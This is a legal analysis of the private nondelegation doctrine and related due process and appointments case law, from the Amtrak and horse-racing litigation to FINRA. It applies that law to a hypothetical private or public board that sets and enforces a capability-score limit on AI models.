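A 1908 railway case gives surprisingly strong support to private standards. Congress had told the American Railway Association to choose a standard height for drawbars, which couple freight cars together, and directed a federal commission to make that height legally binding. The Supreme Court upheld the law in one paragraph, comparing it to a statute that let the Treasury Secretary set standards for imported tea. The precedent may not extend to an AI threshold, because railways mainly needed a common height so that their cars would couple, whereas a limit on dangerous capabilities depends on how much harm people will accept.

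The best-known modern dispute concerns standards written by actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. States and the federal government jointly fund Medicaid, a health programme for people on low incomes, and many states contract with private managed-care organisations to provide the treatment. Those contracts must be "actuarially sound", and the federal government used the standards of two private bodies, the American Academy of Actuaries and the Actuarial Standards Board, to judge whether they were. In 2010 Congress imposed a tax on health insurers. The actuaries' standards required a sound contract to cover taxes, so the states had to pay the organisations enough to cover the new one, and Texas and several other states sued.

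In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), a Fifth Circuit panel left the federal rule standing. Judge Ho, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, wrote that the Constitution does not permit Congress to delegate legislative power, "especially not to private parties". The Supreme Court declined to hear the states' appeal in 2022 (Law&Crime, *SCOTUS Refuses to Hear Medicaid Challenge*). Justice Alito wrote a statement in that appeal, *Texas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, which Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined. He accepted that preliminary legal questions could complicate the appeal, but he thought it showed "the need to clarify the private non-delegation doctrine" in a future case.

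A statement by three justices is not binding, and *Consumers' Research* has since provided only part of the clarification Alito wanted. It covers a private body that sends each recommendation to an agency. When a rule adopts all future editions of a standard, the agency consents only once, before the new text exists. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that is enough. A defender of such a rule would say it is, because the agency can repeal the rule at any time. A critic would answer that companies meanwhile have to obey a text that no official has approved.

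An AI law could raise this problem by accident. Suppose Congress wrote the limit of 70 into the statute but tied it to a test that a private institute revises every year. If the institute replaced easy questions with harder ones, a more dangerous model could score below 70 and go on sale. The institute would have loosened the legal limit even though the number in the statute stayed the same. Congress could prevent this by naming a particular edition of the test, but that edition would go out of date. Having an agency adopt each new edition by regulation would be safer, though slower.

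### Is there a separate private doctrine?

Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, argues that the private nondelegation doctrine is a misreading of the cases. He says judges use the word "delegation" for several different objections, none of which depends on whether the delegate is private. He sorts these objections by the underlying problem, which also indicates how Congress could fix it.

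| Objection | What is wrong | Remedy | Example from an AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver-based | Congress has given away too much power | Narrow the mandate | The statute says only "set a good score" |
| Recipient-based | This delegate may not hold the power | Appoint the delegate properly, or choose another | Members wield federal authority without a constitutional appointment |
| Application-based | The use of the power is unfair | Remove the bias or improve the procedure | Members profit from the score they choose |

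Volokh counts at least four cases in which the Supreme Court upheld grants of power to private parties against the giver-based objection, and none in which it struck one down under Article I. Two of the four concerned the votes of tobacco growers and the height of drawbars. In the others, the Court allowed miners to make rules for local mining districts on public land, and allowed farm-price orders to take effect with the support of two-thirds of producers. In the tobacco case, the Court compared the growers' vote with the President's power to adjust tariffs in *Hampton*. Volokh infers that the same test, whether Congress has supplied an intelligible principle, applies to public and private delegates.

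Volokh addresses the two decisions that seem to contradict him. In *Schechter Poultry*, trade groups could only propose codes. The President could alter or reject a proposal, or write a code himself, and the Court objected to how little guidance Congress had given him. Volokh reads *Carter Coal* as a due process case about biased decision-makers, and the rule against bias also applies to public officials. In 1927, for example, the Court condemned an Ohio arrangement in which a mayor sat as a judge and received part of the fines he imposed.

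The classification affects what Congress should do after a court rules against it. Volokh agrees with the Fifth Circuit that the horse-racing corporation was unconstitutional, but because its members exercised significant federal authority without being appointed as the Constitution requires. In his view, Congress should have changed how the members are appointed, but it instead gave the FTC more control over their rules.

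The best current reply to Volokh's article came two years later in *Consumers' Research*, when the Supreme Court rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that two grants of power, each lawful alone, could be unconstitutional in combination. To do so, the Court had to explain how the ordinary and private nondelegation doctrines differ. A law violates the ordinary doctrine when it authorises an agency to legislate, and it violates the private doctrine when it "allows non-governmental entities to govern". The two "do not operate on the same axis", so a near-violation of one cannot be added to a near-violation of the other. If so, an intelligible principle does not make it lawful for a private body to govern without supervision.

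Justices Alito and Thomas had offered a textual basis for this view in 2015, reasoning that the Constitution gives federal power to Congress, the President and the courts, and that private parties belong to none of them. *Sunshine Anthracite* fits this reading. The Court upheld the coal law in that case because Congress had not entrusted lawmaking to the industry. Another scholar, Paul Larkin, tries to explain the tobacco and farm-price cases by arguing that the private groups in them could only hold regulation back. Volokh responds that this does not explain the mining and drawbar cases.

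The Court did not have to decide in 2025 whether Volokh was right, because the company was subordinate to the FCC in any case. But it named the private doctrine, described what violates it, and did not suggest that good statutory guidance would be a defence. Lower courts will very probably treat the doctrine as separate law. In practice the two sides are closer than they seem. Volokh thinks a constitutional appointment makes private people's power lawful, and he expects his opponents to accept that the same appointment makes those people part of the government.

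### The AI board as a private corporation

Suppose Congress sets up the nine specialists as a private non-profit corporation and tells them to set the score "requisite to protect the public from serious harm". The score becomes binding as soon as they vote. Courts would almost certainly strike this down because no agency has a say in the decision. The members' expertise and independence from industry would not change that. Volokh would think the statute gives enough guidance, but he would still object that the nine hold continuing federal authority without a constitutional appointment.

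If the Commerce Department must approve the score and can change it, the arrangement is much like the coal boards of 1940 and would probably be upheld. It could still fail in court if the statute made the score binding unless the department objected within 60 days. The FCC, by contrast, has already reviewed and set its rate when its 14-day period begins, whereas the Commerce Department's silence on an AI score might mean only that nobody there had read the proposal. A statute that let the department refuse a score but never rewrite it would fall between these two cases. The Court's phrase about an agency's "say-so" supports such a statute, but a challenger could cite the Fifth Circuit's 2022 horse-racing decision.

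Suppose that five of the nine work for AI developers whose released models score between 60 and 69. A limit of 70 would leave all those models on sale and keep out a newcomer's model that scores 74. Without agency approval, this would repeat the problem in *Carter Coal*, where established firms could use public power against a competitor. The newcomer would not have to prove that anyone voted out of self-interest because, as Volokh explains, courts ask whether an arrangement makes bias too probable. Having the President appoint the five would not solve the problem, since a public official also violates due process by making a decision in which they have a financial stake.

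Approval by a disinterested agency generally cures this kind of bias, but approval without real review might be a greater legal risk for the government here than the 2025 decision suggests. When the Court said that approval could be "freely given", it was deciding who held the final power and did not separately examine bias. In a 1993 case, a neutral magistrate had approved the seizure of a house, but the Court still required a prior hearing, partly because the government stood to gain financially. The newcomer could argue by analogy that its rivals' influence remains if the department adopts their score without checking it.

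Congress could reduce the risk and still draw on the developers' knowledge by letting their employees explain the tests to the board but not vote on the score. It would also have to consider financial ties other than employment, because a university professor who owns shares in a developer has much the same interest in the outcome as an employee.

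## How courts decide whether a body is public or private: the Amtrak case

The subordination test applies only to private bodies. If a court finds that a rule-making corporation is public, Congress must instead have given it an intelligible principle to follow, and the people who run it may be Officers of the United States. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court may therefore have to decide whether a body is public or private before choosing a test. Most of the law on this question comes from lawsuits about Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress established in 1970.

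### The Lebron test

Michael Lebron, an artist who made political billboard displays, wanted to put one up in New York's Penn Station. Amtrak refused because of the display's politics, and Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government but not against private companies. Amtrak answered that under its charter it was not a government agency.

The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Justice Scalia, writing for eight justices, held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes when three conditions are met:

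- The government created the corporation by a special law.
- It did so to further governmental objectives.
- It keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

Amtrak met all three. Congress's disclaimer still settled matters within Congress's control, such as whether Amtrak had to follow the statute on agency procedure. But Congress could not decide whether the Constitution bound Amtrak. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the government could escape its most serious constitutional duties by setting up a corporation.

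### The 2008 rail act

Amtrak runs most of its trains on tracks that freight railroads own. Since 1973 the freight railroads have had to give Amtrak's trains preference over their own, but freight traffic still caused long delays for passengers. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), an agency in the Department of Transportation, to write performance standards for passenger trains jointly. If they did not finish within 180 days, any party involved could ask the Surface Transportation Board, a separate federal regulator, to appoint an arbitrator whose decision would be binding.

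The two bodies issued their standards in May 2010. The minimum on-time rate for Amtrak's trains ranged from 80% to 95%, depending on the route and the year. Delays for which a freight railroad was responsible could not exceed 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles, or 45 minutes on a 500-mile journey. Amtrak's own conductors decided who was responsible for each delay.

The standards put legal pressure on the freight railroads in two ways. The railroads had to write them into their contracts with Amtrak "to the extent practicable". If trains missed the standards for two consecutive quarters, the Surface Transportation Board could also investigate. If the Board found that a railroad had failed to give Amtrak preference, it could order the railroad to pay damages. The money could go to Amtrak, which had helped to write the standards and assigned the blame for delays.

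### From private company to government body

The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight railroads, sued, arguing that Congress had given rule-making power to a private company in the industry the rules covered. A federal trial court upheld the law in 2012 without deciding whether Amtrak was private, because it thought the FRA and other parts of the government had enough control over the standards.

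The D.C. Circuit reversed in 2013. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not "a department, agency, or instrumentality" of the government and had told it to operate for profit, and the judges treated those declarations as decisive. They held that Amtrak was private and therefore could not share regulatory power with the FRA, however clear Congress's instructions were.

In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), all nine justices agreed that this ruling could not stand. Justice Kennedy, writing for eight of them, relied on *Lebron* for the point that actual federal control matters more than Congress's label. He extended the point from free speech to the separation of powers, and then looked at how the government controlled Amtrak:

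- **Ownership and leadership:** The Secretary of Transportation held most of Amtrak's stock and sat on its nine-member board. The President appointed seven other directors with the Senate's consent and, in the executive branch's view, could dismiss them at will.
- **Mission and operations:** Congress required Amtrak to offer reduced fares to elderly and disabled passengers and to maintain a route between Louisiana and Florida.
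- **Supervision:** Amtrak had to report to Congress and the President every year, employ an inspector general and answer public requests for records.
- **Money:** It had received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies in its first 43 years.

Kennedy concluded that Amtrak was a governmental entity when it issued the standards, but he did not say which of these facts were necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, some courts still apply the three *Lebron* conditions, while others now consider additional factors. The choice of test could matter for a corporation that depends on Congress for its budget and mission but whose outside members choose most of its directors. It would fail the third *Lebron* condition, but a court that considered other factors might still call it public.

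### What Alito and Thomas thought the Court had left out

Justice Alito joined the majority but wrote separately that if Amtrak was part of the government, its leaders had to meet the constitutional requirements for people who hold government power. The railroads had told the Court that Amtrak's directors did not swear the oath required of federal officers, and the government had not replied. Alito also questioned the position of the ninth director, Amtrak's president, who was chosen by the other eight directors rather than by the US President. On a divided board, this director might cast the deciding vote on a binding standard.

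Justice Thomas agreed only with the result. He thought the Court had focused on the wrong question, because a body can be governmental and still not be allowed to hold the power Congress gave it. In his view, only Congress can make general rules for private conduct, and it must do so by passing a law. The standards helped define what the freight railroads owed Amtrak, so he would have held them invalid even if a regular agency had written them. He admitted that his approach would make government slower, but thought the Constitution's authors had accepted this.

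No other justice joined Thomas's opinion. Under its reasoning, an AI threshold would be at legal risk whoever set it, unless the decision-maker was only finding a fact that Congress had specified. Alito's objections are easier to satisfy because Congress can change how directors take office.

### A public body can still be a competitor

The Supreme Court decided only that Amtrak was governmental, and it sent the other constitutional questions back to the D.C. Circuit. There, the railroads accepted Amtrak's status but argued that the law was still unfair because it let a business with a financial stake regulate its rivals.

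The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). Judge Brown reasoned that giving a self-interested entity regulatory authority over its competitors violates due process, and that the 2008 law was therefore unconstitutional because it gave Amtrak that authority.

For the first premise, Brown had to choose between two precedents. The railroads relied on *Carter Coal*, in which the Supreme Court struck down coal producers' power to set terms for their rivals. The government relied on a 1979 D.C. Circuit case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission who had publicly called for limits on television advertising to children before the commission proposed any. The court let him take part because people who make policy are expected to have opinions about it, and said that only an "unalterably closed mind" would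 disqualify a rule-maker. Brown replied that the commissioner had prejudged the issue but had no money at stake. She followed *Carter Coal*, which she read as mainly about self-interest rather than private status.

Under this distinction, an AI board member who has argued for years that advanced models are dangerous could normally vote on a limit on their capabilities, even if developers objected. The same would not be true of a board that earned money from a competing model.

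The second premise was harder to establish. The government pointed to Amtrak's public duties, which the Supreme Court had just emphasised. Brown answered that ordinary companies remain self-interested even though they too must obey laws that reduce their profits. Congress had told Amtrak to maximise its revenue. It had also allowed Amtrak's officers to earn more than their counterparts at other railroads in any year when Amtrak took no federal assistance. Amtrak also competes with the freight railroads for time on the same tracks, though not for passengers.

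The government also argued that Amtrak did not regulate anyone, because the railroads could refuse impracticable contract terms and their duty to give preference was older than the standards. Brown replied that the railroads still had a legal duty to try to include the terms. The standards also made an investigation more likely, which gave the railroads a strong incentive to obey. A body can therefore have regulatory power even if another agency imposes the penalties.

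Brown concluded that Congress must choose whether a corporation it charters will compete in a market or regulate it. The decision fits Volokh's reading of *Carter Coal*; he had filed a brief supporting the railroads. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation placed the decision closer to the private nondelegation doctrine, describing it as that doctrine's logic under the name of due process.

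The analogy with *Carter Coal* is imperfect. The coal producers could keep the profits from rules that hurt their rivals, whereas much of Amtrak's gain would have reduced its need for public subsidy. Brown declined to rely on the cases that forbid judges to decide matters in which they have a financial interest, because courts are more tolerant of bias in rule-making. Her ruling therefore rested on one Supreme Court precedent, *Carter Coal* itself, from 1936. The Supreme Court has not reviewed her extension of that precedent to a public body, and courts outside the D.C. Circuit don't have to follow it.

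### The arbitrator

The government's best answer to the charge of self-interest was that the FRA had to agree to the standards. If the FRA could refuse anything that served only Amtrak, Amtrak's motives would matter less. But Brown held that the FRA could not keep Amtrak in check, because the arbitrator could side with Amtrak and impose standards that the FRA opposed.

The arbitrator's appointment was a separate defect. An arbitrator who could settle binding standards would hold significant federal authority, and no higher official could review the decision. Under the Constitution, an officer with no supervisor must be appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, but Congress had let the Surface Transportation Board choose the arbitrator. The government argued that the arbitrator would decide only one narrow dispute. Brown answered that the test was whether the arbitrator had a supervisor,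 not how narrow the dispute was. Appointing a private arbitrator would not have helped, because a private person would then have been making federal rules.

Amtrak and the FRA had reached agreement in 2010, so nobody had appointed an arbitrator. The court considered the arbitration provision anyway, because each side had negotiated knowing that an arbitrator could impose an answer if they failed to agree, which gave both a reason to compromise.

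### How the court repaired the law

In 2017 the trial court cancelled the 2010 standards, with the agreement of both sides. It also struck down the whole process for writing new ones. The government appealed the second ruling, arguing that removing the arbitrator would be enough.

In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018), the D.C. Circuit agreed by two votes to one. Judge Millett wrote that the problem had been Amtrak's power to use arbitration to impose standards over the objections of a neutral agency, and never Amtrak's participation itself. Without the arbitrator, no standard could take effect unless the FRA independently decided that it served the public interest. She compared this with the second coal law, under which a federal commission had the final say.

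Judge Tatel dissented. According to the majority, he read the 2016 decision as excluding Amtrak from the regulatory process altogether. Parts of that decision support him. Brown had written that government oversight would not have cured the first coal law, and had doubted that the FRA had any duty to protect the freight railroads. But she had also distinguished the cases that allowed self-interested groups to act jointly with an agency, reasoning that the arbitrator weakened the FRA. Millett's reading, which accounts for that distinction, is now the law of the circuit.

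Amtrak can still refuse a standard because the law requires the two bodies to act jointly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported the railroads, objected that this gave Amtrak a unilateral veto over rules for its competitors. Under Millett's approach, the veto is acceptable because Amtrak cannot use it to impose anything, much as the tobacco growers could only refuse inspection. Thomas had already rejected this reasoning in 2015, pointing out that after the tobacco case the Supreme Court had treated a discretionary veto as legislative power when it struck down Congress's practice of vetoing executive decisions without passing a law.

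The Supreme Court declined to hear the railroads' appeal in June 2019, and Amtrak and the FRA restarted work on the standards the next month. After consulting the railroads, states, unions and passenger groups, and receiving more than 320 public comments, the FRA issued a new rule, *Metrics and Minimum Standards for Intercity Passenger Rail Service* (Federal Register, 2020). It requires at least 80% of a train's passengers to reach their stop within 15 minutes of the scheduled time. The standard counts passengers rather than trains, so a late arrival at a busy stop matters more than one at a quiet stop.

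Amtrak contributed extensively to the draft and commented on the final text, but the FRA stated that it had "ultimately determined the contents" as the agency with rule-making authority. The Surface Transportation Board (2021) then set up a staff working group to prepare to enforce the new requirements. Congress got the standards for passenger trains more than twelve years after asking for them.

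### An AI corporation that both regulates and competes

Suppose Congress creates a government corporation to develop AI models, sell access to them and set the maximum score a model can have and still be released. The President appoints all nine directors and can dismiss them. Congress tells them to maximise revenue and to set the score "requisite to protect the public from serious harm". The corporation sets the limit at 70. Its own best model scores 66, but a rival has built one that scores 74 and so cannot be released.

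The corporation meets all three *Lebron* conditions, so it would count as public even if Congress had declared it private. It would not need an agency's approval under the private nondelegation doctrine, and its mandate would pass the intelligible principle test. The rival would still have a strong due process claim under the 2016 decision, because the corporation sells a competing product, is directed to make money and has banned the better model. As with the private board, the rival would not have to prove that anyone acted out of self-interest.

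The case would be harder to decide if the corporation built models only for government departments and sold nothing to the public. A developer could argue that the corporation still competed with it for chips and electricity, as Amtrak competed with freight railroads for track. But the rail standards directly affected whose trains moved first, while a limit on capability scores does not allocate chips. The developer would also find it harder to show that the corporation was self-interested if it had no instruction to maximise revenue.

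A corporation that sold only safety tests would have a different conflict of interest, because it could earn more by requiring developers to buy its tests. Its competitors would be rival testing companies, and developers would be its customers. Developers challenging its rules would therefore have to extend the 2016 decision to a regulator that profits from them without competing with them. *Carter Coal* gives them some support, since the Court there objected to power over "the business of another, and especially of a competitor".

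Congress could avoid most of these problems by letting the corporation propose a score and having the Commerce Department decide. The 2018 decision suggests that the two could even set the score jointly, if the department could refuse any proposal and no arbitrator could overrule the department. But if new evidence then persuaded the department to lower the limit from 70 to 60, the corporation could veto the change so that it could keep selling its own model. Current law in the D.C. Circuit might allow that, but Congress could prevent it by giving the corporation a right to comment instead of a veto.

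## Private bodies that also enforce their rules

Congress could give the Commerce Department the final say over the score of 70 and still leave a private board to investigate and fine developers who exceed it. Enforcement raises a different problem from rule-writing because an agency can review a draft rule before anyone has to obey it, while a search or suspension affects someone immediately. American courts disagree about whether an agency controls a private body if it can only reverse that body's penalties afterwards. The cases concerned horse racing, but Congress had copied the arrangement from the securities industry.

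### FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets with the help of self-regulatory organisations, which are industry-funded private bodies that write and enforce rules for their members under its supervision. The best known, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), covers brokerage firms. Under the Maloney Act of 1938, FINRA proposes rules and the SEC approves them if they are consistent with the Act. The SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules as it thinks necessary. Member firms agree to obey FINRA's rules and disciplinary decisions. FINRA hears cases against its members, and the SEC can then review the outcome afresh.

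Federal appeals courts upheld this arrangement several times between 1952 and 1982. According to the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), they did so because the SEC controlled both the rules and their enforcement. In the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan read the same cases more narrowly, finding that they relied largely on the SEC's power over the rules and that none considered whether a private body may hold executive power, the power to carry out the law.

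The D.C. Circuit limited FINRA's power to expel firms in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had sought to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, from the securities industry before the SEC could review the decision. At a preliminary stage of the lawsuit, the court held that the private nondelegation doctrine did not allow this. Expulsion would force the firm to shut down, so a later victory before the SEC would be an "academic exercise". The court did not decide whether FINRA's enforcement powers were valid in general. Its reasoning depended on harm that the SEC could not undo, which a refundable fine would not obviously cause.

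### The Horseracing Authority

Thirty-eight state systems regulated American horse racing before 2020. Congress then replaced much of this with national rules on drugs and track safety for thoroughbreds, and put a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of them. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally deals with competition and consumer protection, oversees the Authority.

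The Authority's board has nine directors, five from outside the horse industry and four from within. A nominating committee of seven independent members, drawn from business, sports and academia, chose the first directors and recommends people for vacancies. Only the board can remove a director, by a two-thirds vote. The Authority also sets its own budget and funds itself with fees on the industry. The FTC therefore has less power over the Authority's leadership and money than the FCC has over the company that helps run the telephone subsidies.

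The Authority drafts rules on banned drugs, laboratory testing, racetracks, investigations and penalties. The FTC publishes each draft for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject it. Owners, trainers, jockeys and others must register with the Authority and agree to follow its rules before they can take part in the races it covers.

Congress also let the Authority investigate suspected violations, issue subpoenas (legal demands for evidence), impose penalties and sue in federal court. For drug cases, the Authority had to hire another organisation to investigate and bring charges, and it chose another private body. Anyone the Authority penalises can ask an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within an agency, to decide the matter afresh (de novo). The FTC can then review the judge's decision, also afresh.

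Duncan describes a veterinarian who forgot to clear two buckets of a newly banned substance out of his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer and found them two weeks after the ban began. The veterinarian had bought the substance long before the ban and had not tried to use it on a horse, but he was fined $5,000 and barred from practice for 14 months. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

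### From the 2022 ruling to the 2025 remand

The original Act required the FTC to approve any draft rule that was "consistent" with the Act and with rules the FTC had already approved. The FTC therefore could not reject a rule just because it disagreed with the policy. When the Authority proposed limits on which horseshoes could be used in races, the FTC told objectors that it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit struck down the Act in 2022 because of this limit on the FTC's review.

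Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, language it copied almost exactly from the Maloney Act. Every appeals court that has considered the amended Act has upheld the Authority's role in writing rules. The challengers objected that a rule the FTC disliked could bind the industry while the FTC went through the slow process of changing it. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits answered that the FTC could prevent this by delaying when new rules take effect.

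The dispute over enforcement continued after the amendment. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's enforcement powers in 2023, the Fifth Circuit struck them down in July 2024, and the Eighth Circuit upheld them that September. The Supreme Court kept the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold, so the national rules stayed in effect, as the Associated Press reported in *Supreme Court allows national horse racing safety rules to stay in effect* (2024). On 30 June 2025, the Court set aside all three appeals court judgments and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided.

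Both sides claimed that the new precedent helped them. The Authority, usually known as HISA, said in a statement on the order that the ruling agreed with every district court that had heard the horse-racing cases. The challengers' lawyer responded in the National HBPA's *HBPA Confident That 5th Circuit Will Rule HISA Unconstitutional a Third Time* that the FTC cannot appoint or remove the Authority's directors. Neither the Fifth nor the Sixth Circuit changed its position on enforcement, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by June 2026.

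### Whether later review amounts to control

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both apply the test from *Consumers' Research*, which requires the Authority to be subordinate to the FTC. They disagree about whether the FTC's power to review a penalty is enough to make the Authority subordinate.

Chief Judge Sutton, who wrote the Sixth Circuit's opinion, emphasised that the Authority's decision does not become final until the FTC has had an opportunity to review it, and that the FTC can reverse any penalty. The FTC or its judge can also suspend a penalty during the review. The Supreme Court had treated a similar right to de novo review as evidence that the FCC controlled its private company. Sutton acknowledged that letting private people decide whom to investigate seems contrary to normal practice. But private detectives and privately hired prosecutors have helped to enforce American law, so he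 thought the right question was whether the government supervised these private enforcers.

Duncan emphasised that before the FTC sees a case, the Authority may have investigated an owner, searched his property, charged him, heard the case and fined him. He counted each of these steps as enforcement. He compared the Act to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and issue tickets, with the police department and the mayor reviewing the fines. The enthusiasts would be enforcing the speed limit, he reasoned, even if the mayor could cancel every ticket.

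The FTC may also never decide whether a penalty was justified. In one case the Authority imposed a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban on a woman after private investigators had questioned her and searched her barn and her mother's car. She appealed, then settled with the Authority, which ended the appeal. Duncan expected many people to settle, and in such cases only a private body has enforced the law.

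Duncan persuasively distinguishes this case from *Consumers' Research*. The private company's projections had no legal effect until the FCC acted on them, but the Authority's penalties take effect immediately unless the FTC or its judge grants a stay. Sutton described the FTC as reviewing a "proposed" penalty before it takes effect, which is true only when someone obtains a stay. He replies that the FTC has control because it can grant a stay, whether or not it does.

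### Whether the FTC could take control by rule

The Sixth Circuit's second reason for upholding the Act was that the FTC, which can rewrite the Authority's rules, can also control how the Authority enforces them. Sutton thought the FTC could give suspects a free lawyer, raise the burden of proof, order the Authority to drop an investigation, or require it to get permission before starting one. In September 2025 the Authority itself proposed a rule requiring it to get the FTC's approval before issuing a subpoena or filing a lawsuit, and the FTC adopted the rule in December.

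Duncan answered that such rules would rewrite the Act. Congress had told the FTC, the Authority and the anti-doping contractor to act "each within the scope of their powers and responsibilities", and had given the Authority the powers to investigate and sue. For deceptive practices in horse sales, by contrast, Congress let the Authority only "recommend" that the FTC take action. Duncan inferred that Congress knew how to put the FTC in charge and had chosen not to do so elsewhere. On this reasoning, the FTC had no power to require the Authority to get its approval before suing.

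Sutton disputed the inference, arguing that the FTC needed less help with deceptive sales, which it regularly handles, than with the details of racing. He also pointed out that Congress had never called the Authority's enforcement power exclusive, and that courts should read a statute as constitutional where they fairly can.

The two judges also disagreed about *Whitman*, which bars an agency from curing an invalid delegation by limiting its own power. Duncan cited it to argue that the FTC could not repair the Act by rule. Sutton replied that *Whitman* concerned an agency trying to supply guidance that Congress had left out. He wrote that the question here was whether Congress had given the FTC power over the Authority, and that the FTC's use of that power was evidence that Congress had.

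In August 2026, the government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues) further supported Sutton's reading. It cites provisions that require FTC approval for the Authority's rules on investigations, subpoenas, disciplinary hearings and penalties. These provisions make it hard to argue that the FTC has no say over investigations. The government's argument is weaker for lawsuits, because Congress expressly let the Authority sue and did not mention FTC approval.

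### How the SEC's powers differ from the FTC's

The challengers won in the Fifth Circuit without having to attack FINRA, because Duncan accepted their argument that the SEC has much more control over FINRA's enforcement than the FTC has over the Authority's. The table follows his reading of the two statutes.

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the Horseracing Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the amendment |
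| Review penalties afresh | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate and enforce the rules itself | Yes | No |
| File civil lawsuits to enforce the statute | Yes, and only the SEC may do so | No, only the Authority may do so |
| Remove the private body's directors | Yes, for cause | No |
| End the private body's enforcement role | Yes | No |

These powers let the SEC intervene while a case is under way, or replace FINRA if it performs badly. But Duncan expressly left open whether they are enough to make FINRA's role constitutional. His speeding example would apply to FINRA too, since it also investigates and punishes before the SEC reviews a case. If the Supreme Court adopted his view that review afterward comes too late, FINRA would have to rely on the SEC's other powers to defend its disciplinary process.

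Duncan rejected the challengers' other main arguments. The challengers said the directors were regulating competitors, as in *Carter Coal*, but Congress had barred people with financial interests in the horses from the board, and the challengers had not proved that any director had a conflict. One racing company argued that the directors were improperly appointed Officers of the United States, which is close to Volokh's view. Duncan found that the Authority met none of the three *Lebron* conditions, so it was private and the rules on appointing officers did not apply.

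### What a facial challenge requires

Both lawsuits were facial challenges, in which the challenger can win only by showing that the government could not lawfully apply the statute in any circumstances. In an as-applied challenge, such as Alpine's, the challenger objects only to how the government or a private body is treating it. Such a challenge is easier to win, but a win leaves the rest of the statute in force.

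The Sixth Circuit relied heavily on this difference. Sutton wrote that a court should consider the circumstances in which a law is most likely to be constitutional, and he gave the example of a jockey filmed striking a horse too often. The Authority would not need a subpoena or a search, and the only question would be the size of the penalty. He also declined to rule separately on the Authority's power to sue, because the Authority had never filed such a lawsuit and Oklahoma had challenged the enforcement provisions as a whole.

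Sauer and colleagues developed the same example in their Supreme Court brief. The Authority limits how often a jockey may use a riding crop during a race. It could find a violation by watching a video, and an administrative law judge or the FTC could then watch the same video and decide independently. The Authority's finding would in effect be a recommendation that the government could accept or reject. If that arrangement is lawful, they argue, the facial challenge fails even if the Authority's searches and subpoenas are unconstitutional.

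Duncan's opinion came two months before that brief, but it contains an answer to it. The jockey's penalty would begin as soon as the Authority announced it, unless the judge or the FTC intervened. A suspension already in effect is more than a recommendation, and a jockey who won his appeal would still have missed races.

The government could reply that a facial challenge fails if even one application is lawful, and that the judge might stay the jockey's suspension before he missed a race. The answer would then depend on whether the Authority had exercised governmental power merely by charging him and finding him guilty. Duncan would say it had, because he regards charging and judging as enforcement in themselves. For the same reason, he thought the case suited a facial challenge. The challengers objected to who held the power, and using it carefully would not remove that objection.

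Sutton accepted that some structural defects invalidate every use of a power. If an officer's appointment is unconstitutional, for example, the officer can never lawfully act. But he thought the FTC's supervision could vary from one case to another, so courts should wait for a case in which it had failed. Waiting is the better approach if supervision depends on what the FTC does, but it would not help if supervision depends on what Congress wrote, as Duncan believes.

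Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. In August the Authority and then the government asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's. Sauer and colleagues urged the Court to take the two August petitions and hold Oklahoma's until it had decided them. They argued that the appeals courts disagree only about enforcement, and that the Court should examine the reasoning of the one court that struck down the provisions. All three petitions were pending in late August.

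### An AI board that can fine developers or suspend a release

Suppose the nine specialists run a private corporation and propose the score, but the Commerce Department can change it. The rule-writing would then be lawful in both circuits. Suppose Congress also lets the board inspect models, fine developers and suspend a release for 90 days, and a developer can ask the department to review any penalty from scratch. A company then releases a model that scores 74, and the board fines the company $20 million and suspends the model.

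The Sixth Circuit would probably reject a facial challenge to these powers, particularly if the department could also regulate the board's investigations. The Fifth Circuit would probably strike them down, since the board could inspect, charge and punish a company without the department's involvement. Duncan would also let developers sue early. He let the horsemen sue before breaking a rule because they already had to cooperate with investigations. A developer in the Sixth Circuit might have to wait to sue until the board had acted against it.

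The suspension is more open to legal challenge than the fine, because the department could refund $20 million but not three months of lost sales, during which competitors might release better models. A start-up with only one model could argue, as Alpine did, that it would be out of business before anyone reviewed the decision. A large company with many other products could not make that argument, and would have to persuade a court to extend *Alpine* from the closure of a firm to the loss of a market. Even the Sixth Circuit said it would hear an as-applied challenge if the Authority forced a company to shut down.

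An inspection can also do permanent harm. If the board's inspectors learned how a company's unreleased model worked, a later ruling in the company's favour could not undo the disclosure. A company in a hurry to resume sales might also accept a smaller fine and change its model to satisfy the board, even if it thought the board was wrong. The department would then have no decision to review.

The best argument for letting the board act first is that some dangers require an immediate response. If a model on sale could help people make a biological weapon, a review lasting several months would defeat the purpose of the limit. But Congress could keep review before a suspension short by requiring the board to send its test results to a department official, who would decide within a day whether to issue a temporary order. The government would then be responsible for the suspension from the start.

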